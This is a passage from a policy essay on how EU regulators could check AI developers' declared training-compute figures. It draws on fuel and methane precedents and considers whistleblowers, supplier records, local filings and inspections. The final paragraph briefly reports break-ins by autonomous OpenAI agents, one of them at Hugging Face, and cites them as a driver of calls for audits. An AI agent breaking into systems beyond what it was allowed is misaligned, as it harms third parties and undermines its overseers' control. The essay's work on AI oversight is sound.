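Both sides would also have to count the same things. OECD's *Towards interoperable carbon intensity metrics* addresses a similar problem for industrial emissions, separating figures that regulators can compare directly from those they must adjust first. For compute, regulators might need to subtract repeated calculations or convert between number formats.

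The EU could approve either a country's rules or an individual developer's records, as it plans to do for fuel. California wouldn't qualify under the country route because it doesn't require a compute figure. The developer route looks more practical. One company usually trains a model from start to finish, so the evidence should be easier to trace than the gas in an LNG tanker. Tracing is harder when a developer builds on another company's open model, because the AI Act counts the earlier training too. A missing record from the first company would leave the same gap as buying gas at a trading hub.

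The EU might postpone such a test, as it did for fuel, if AI developers threatened to keep their best models out of Europe. *AI Cap-and-Trade* raises the risk of "AI leakage", in which companies move to avoid the cost of a rule. Moving a data centre would not help a developer, though, if the rule applied wherever it sold the model. European customers could probably also switch to a rival model more easily than a gas company could replace its supplier in a shortage. That advantage would disappear if all the leading developers refused together, with their government's support.

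### Events that could contradict a declared figure

A leaked scheduler log would be the most direct evidence, since it would show the job, the chips and the hours. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation, and that whistleblower programmes need no new technology. But an engineer who knows how long a run took may never see what the company told the regulator. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the declarations that relate to their own work. A company could still dispute a leaked file or restrict the information to a few loyal staff.

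A supplier's records would be harder to dismiss because the developer didn't write them. They would be most useful for checking developers that rent their chips. Google trains models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company has billing records for that training.

Suppliers and developers also give information to local authorities. Globaia's *Datacenter Buildout* lists 11,000 H100 chips and about 1,448 older A100s at a site in Atlanta that the AI developer xAI uses. The numbers come from documents that were submitted to a local development body and reported by Business Insider in 2025. At 40% utilisation, the H100s alone could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. This is again only an upper limit, but it could give a regulator a reason to ask for the logs if the company had not notified anyone of a large model.

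Lawsuits can expose internal documents that a company would never publish, as the congressional inquiry into oil companies did. But the opposing party would need a reason to request compute records, and a judge might keep them sealed. A lawsuit claiming that a company misled investors about the cost of a model would be more likely to reveal them than one about harm from a chatbot.

A regulator's inspection is the most promising of these events because it doesn't depend on luck. The Commission could ask a developer just below the threshold for its scheduler log, chip counters and cloud bills, and compare them with the estimate. One large discrepancy might lead only to a fine, but similar errors at several developers would suggest a problem with the method. The Commission could then revise its guidelines to favour logs over assumed utilisation. Like the corrections to the American and Canadian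 methane inventories, that revision probably wouldn't need a new law, though making metering compulsory might.

Pressure could also come from an event unrelated to any compute figure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* links recent calls for independent oversight to lawsuits over chatbots and to break-ins by autonomous OpenAI agents, including one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who want audits after such an incident mostly want to know what a model can do and how the company controls it. But if they get inspectors on site, those inspectors could also ask for the compute logs.
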